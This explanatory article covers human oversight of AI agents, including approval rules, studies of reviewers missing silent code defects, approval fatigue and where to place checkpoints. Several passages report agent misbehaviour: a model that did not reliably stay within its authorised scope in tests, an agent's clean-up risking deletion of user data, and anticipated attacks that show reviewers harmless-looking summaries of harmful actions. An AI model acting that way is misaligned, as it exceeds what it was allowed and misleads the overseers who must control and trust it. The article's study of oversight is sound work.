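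To protect app owners, the notice also tells app stores to have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may use their apps. An agent may not use an app unless its developer has agreed. Under such a rule, Amazon wouldn't have to block Meta's Muse from its shopping app, because Muse would be barred unless Amazon agreed.

Mondaq's guide distinguishes ethics review before launch from approval during use in its discussion of China's ethics review measures, which ten government departments issued in March 2026. Ethics reviewers decide whether a company may use an agent for a certain job and how much autonomy it gets, while a person at an approval point decides whether a particular payment, email or dismissal goes ahead. An employer could pass an ethics review for the screening agent and still need the recruiter to check each rejection.

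### Approval, supervision or a right to object

None of these rules requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. Some require someone to take part before a decision is made, some require that someone be able to stop it, and others require someone to review it only if the affected person complains.

| Rule | Who must comply | What a person has to do | Binding from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: high-risk systems | Providers, with related duties for deployers | Supervise, with the power to overrule or stop | December 2027 or August 2028 |
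| AI Act, Article 14: remote biometric identification | Providers and deployers | Two people confirm each match before anyone acts on it | December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making significant decisions about people | Take a real part in each decision, or usually review it on request if an exception applies | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The same organisations in the UK | Review most decisions on request | February 2026 |
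| California's dismissal law | Employers | Take part in the decision to fire | Adopted September 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Approve significant or irreversible steps | Voluntary |
| China's framework | Nobody directly | Make reserved decisions, authorise others and keep the final say | Policy, not law |

The binding rules that require human review before a decision takes effect all concern decisions about individuals. They cover the screening agent, but no law in the table requires anyone to approve the purchasing agent's $400 order, or even a $40,000 one. Sector rules, including those from financial supervisors, fill some of the gaps, but the cybersecurity agencies' advice on infrastructure is voluntary. For most purchases, the company that runs the agent, its bank and the payment network decide whether to ask for approval.

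Some lawyers advise companies to go further. Mondaq's guide recommends that agents, as a rule, not complete payments, refunds or purchase confirmations from start to finish. Agents can collect documents and calculate amounts, but the department requesting the payment and the finance department should both check it, and a manager should approve large sums. The guide also advises, in principle, against letting an agent delete logs or raise its own permissions on its own.

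The guide also warns against requiring approval for everything, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them mechanically. It would let agents search public information and sort ordinary documents without approval, with occasional checks afterwards. Where approval is necessary, the software should refuse the action unless someone approves it. If the manager is on holiday, the toner order is then delayed rather than paid for without approval.

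## How well human approval works

In a 2026 experiment, people who checked an AI agent's code fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors and were usually confident about the ones they missed. Most research on how people review agents comes from programming, where agents spread early and researchers can test whether the result is correct. This research gives a good idea of why people miss errors and how their habits change as they get used to an agent, but it is less useful for estimating how many errors a shopper or a freight clerk would miss.

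### Errors that pass the obvious checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, run it, change it and question the agent before handing it in. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an error that an automatic check caught, and in two it had a silent defect, an error the check missed. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the check covered only basic functions.

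In one task, the agent's code had to calculate a member's balance from a list of charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error. To find it, a participant had to read the code closely, or try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

Few participants simply accepted the code. The table follows the 71 completed tasks that had a silent defect:

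| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, bringing the total fixed to 28. In 23 of the 43 failures, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In five others, they saw the evidence but misread it.

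In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so an employer can't find the weak approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors, while beginners fixed 17%. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference.

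Participants seemed to be more careful after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible error, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could be partly chance. If the extra care does fade this quickly, it would rarely help reviewers catch errors in a workplace where 1% of actions are wrong, because they would see about a hundred correct actions for every wrong one.

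In the experiment, by contrast, four of every six tasks contained an error, which gave participants unusually good reason to be suspicious. But nothing important depended on the result, and one participant said they would check a high-stakes task more. Feedback may also help, since participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier code performed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

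### How checking changes with experience

Professional developers don't try to check everything either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents. The researchers and 12 of the users worked at Microsoft. The users did much of their oversight before the agent started, by listing actions it must never take, which is a form of advance authorisation, and by working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

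Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with one of four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. But a reviewer who relied on the supplied tests would have missed every silent defect in the Python experiment. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is even riskier, because the reviewer is least able to notice mistakes there.

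The developers also checked the agent's work more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on the developer's knowledge of the code when making decisions about the wider system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews record what developers say they do, so they don't measure how many errors each approach lets through.

Anthropic has used usage data from its programming agent, Claude Code, to measure how people supervise it. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each action towards monitoring the agent.

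Growing trust may be only part of the explanation. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and some users may just be changing a setting they never liked, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier). People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent works well for.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. This could be a sign of approval fatigue, in which people face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve, but careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know how many of the approved actions were wrong.

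### When output outgrows review

Even careful reviewers can fall behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers during a company's push to double output with AI. Developers submit each change to the shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague would normally review before it takes effect. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

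If those changes cover the same period, then for every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. Later there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and skipped 99. People were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number they skipped had grown ninefold. Reviews also became less thorough. The load per reviewer had doubled, but a typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

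It isn't clear how much harm this did. Developers each undid 1.4 times as many changes as before but submitted 1.8 times as many, so the share they undid fell. This is only partly reassuring, because developers can't undo a mistake until somebody notices it, and people were looking at a smaller share of the changes.

Public software projects show a similar difference. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed pull requests with traceable AI involvement less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Many developers probably use AI without leaving a trace, which would make the comparison less reliable.

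Some developers now use AI to cope with the volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Between 13% and 23% had it write review comments autonomously. This can save a lot of time, but an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, as the manager in Anthropic's shop experiment did with the agent it oversaw.

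### From code to payments and freight

A shopper approving an agent's purchase of a lamp has an easier job than a programmer approving its code. She knows what she wanted and can see a wrong total or an unfamiliar shop on the screen. The errors she has to catch will more often resemble the visible failures in the Python experiment than the silent defects.

Other errors in commerce, such as BNY's wrong York, the wrong pickup day in a freight order or the runner's trail shoes, are as hard to spot as the missing refunds. To find them, a reviewer has to go back to the original request and ask what could be wrong with this particular item. Programmers often failed to do that even when they had several minutes.

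The percentages themselves don't carry over to other settings. Even within the Python experiment, participants fixed 8% of the errors in one task and 75% in another, so there is little reason to expect people in a payments office to fix 39%, the experiment's average.

The developers' habits may not work well elsewhere either. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code, and an agent that works for half an hour gives her time to interrupt it. A bank transfer happens in a single step, and the money may have left by the time a supervisor notices it on a dashboard. A firm that supervised payments the way experienced Claude Code users supervise coding would therefore lose much of the benefit of being able to interrupt the agent.

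### The argument that oversight wears people out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it. A person who approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it herself, so she gradually loses the skill and knowledge of the situation she needs to spot an error. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system becomes more capable. For example, a payment clerk who hasn't corrected an address for two years may have forgotten which client always means the York in Australia when it writes "York".

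Automation bias also makes human approval less reliable, as does anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming a view. Approval fatigue makes both worse because tired reviewers are less likely to stop and think.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions and judge agents partly by how often users approve their work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over accurate ones, which will make the next reviewer's job harder. This hypothesis about training is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect in a deployed agent.

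One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. According to the paper, the two differ because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as they happen. That is a good answer for a long programming job but less convincing for the lamp purchase, since checking one shopping basket is a lot like checking one search result.

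Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs are necessary but not enough, because a reviewer still needs the attention and expertise to use them. They also reject the view that better-behaved models will soon make oversight unnecessary, since that would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

The case is strongest for short-term effects. Much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from studies of chatbots and older forms of automation. The Python experiment shows that people miss errors, but each person took part only briefly, so it can't show that overseeing agents made them worse at it. A study that tested the same payment clerks before and after a year of approving an agent's work would provide much better evidence.

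The proposed remedies would be useful even if the long-term damage turns out to be small:

- **Answer first.** The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's.
- **Planted errors.** The company slips known mistakes into the queue and counts how many the reviewer catches.
- **Practice.** Staff regularly do the work without the agent.
- **Rest and rotation.** Nobody approves requests for hours on end.
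- **Separate interests.** The reviewer doesn't gain from a particular decision, unlike a WISeR clinician whose employer earns money from refusals.

Planted errors are especially useful because they show what share of errors a reviewer catches, which approval rates can't. The software has to remove the planted errors before they take effect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff for other purposes.

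### Fewer checkpoints in better places

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) responds to approval fatigue by proposing fewer human decisions at better-chosen points, with companies relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. It cites OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

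Too many requests can also be a security problem. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

Choosing better which actions people review could save time. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 1% are wrong. Reviewers spend 30 seconds on each action they check and catch 70% of the errors among those actions. The company can have them review every action, or only a flagged 5% that contains 60 of the 100 errors.

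| | Review everything | Review the flagged 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 10,000 | 500 |
| Errors among them | 100 | 60 |
| Staff time per day | 83 hours | About 4 hours |
| Errors caught | 70 | 42 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 58 |

Reviewing everything takes about ten full-time employees and catches 28 more errors. At the office manager's rate of $60 an hour, the extra 79 hours cost about $4,750, or $170 for each additional error caught. That is worth paying if a typical error sends $5,000 to the wrong account with no way to recover it, but not if it wastes a $100 truck trip.

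The comparison also assumes reviewers stay equally alert in both cases, which is unlikely. If reading 10,000 mostly correct items lowered the catch rate to 40%, reviewing everything would catch 40 errors, fewer than the 42 caught by reviewing only the flagged 5%. About one in eight flagged items is wrong, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking.

One good week isn't enough evidence to relax the checks safely. If a reviewer caught every error, about 300 correct actions in a row would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. If she catches only 70% of errors, she needs about 430 in a row with no errors found, because she may have missed some. These figures assume a random sample of similar actions, so a record of $40 orders isn't evidence about $40,000 ones. The company may also have to start counting again when the supplier replaces the model.

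### Finding the right 5%

The saving depends on how well the flag picks out errors. If the flagged 5% were chosen at random, it would contain only about five of the 100 errors, and reviewers would catch three or four of them.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can pick out the decisions a person should check. One of their tests uses 100 real programming sessions, with cases where the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The models saw only what happened before the user's feedback. None of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the test's three measures, even with a method that organised the evidence for them.

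Those scores don't measure how many errors a flagged 5% would contain, but they are a reason to test how well a flag works before relying on it. Flagging may be easier in payments, where simple rules can catch many risky items, such as changed bank accounts. A company can also have people review a small random sample of unflagged actions. In the example, reviewing 200 a day would take less than two hours and find about four errors a week, enough to show over a few months what kinds of mistakes the flag misses.

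Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, go further and test the agent, the flag and the reviewer as one system. Their framework has three steps:

1. The agent works through a set of realistic cases, and software scores the results.
2. The framework compares rules for sending results to a person and picks the cheapest one that reaches a target.
3. It tests that rule on cases it hasn't used before.

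The second step is to choose the rule π that minimises C(π), subject to R(π) ≥ Y. Here C is the combined cost of the agent and the human review, R is the share of cases that the agent and reviewer together get right, and Y is the target for R.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On its own, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. A company that compared only the agents' accuracy would miss that GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review.

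The target is low, since almost a quarter of the audits could still be wrong. It also seems low for the amount of review, because a perfect reviewer who corrected a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits would raise its accuracy to about 83%. The framework may assume a fallible reviewer or require a wide statistical margin, or the agent's confidence may be a poor guide to which audits need review. Whoever uses the framework has to specify how the human reviewer behaves, so a company that assumes its staff catch every error will get an overly optimistic result. It could get a more realistic estimate by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch.

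### Why imperfect approval is still worth having

A reviewer who misses three errors in ten still stops the other seven. Her review may be the last chance to prevent a loss when a payment can't be recovered. She may also know things that were never in the agent's records.

Limits set in advance are a poor substitute for human approval if the agent doesn't keep to them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Astra was a general-purpose model, not a purchasing agent, but the tests show that a leading developer couldn't yet count on its newest model to keep to its limits.

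OpenAI's decision not to release the model was a well-placed human checkpoint, because a few people with test results made one choice that affected every future user. If they had released it, each user would have had to notice alone when it overstepped, often from a short summary on a screen.

The case also shows a limit of approval screens. A person can refuse only the actions she is shown, and an agent that exceeds its authority may never request approval unless the surrounding software forces it to.

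Keeping some review also gives a company the evidence it needs to reduce review elsewhere. If nobody checks any of an agent's orders, the company learns about errors only from complaints, and it may wrongly conclude that the agent made no errors if no one complains.

The main danger is that a company keeps the approval step mostly to shift responsibility to someone else. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that a user can be formally responsible for work she doesn't understand well enough to judge. If a clerk has two seconds for each payment and her manager coaches her to reject fewer, her approval does little to protect the client, but she is still recorded as the approver when money goes missing.
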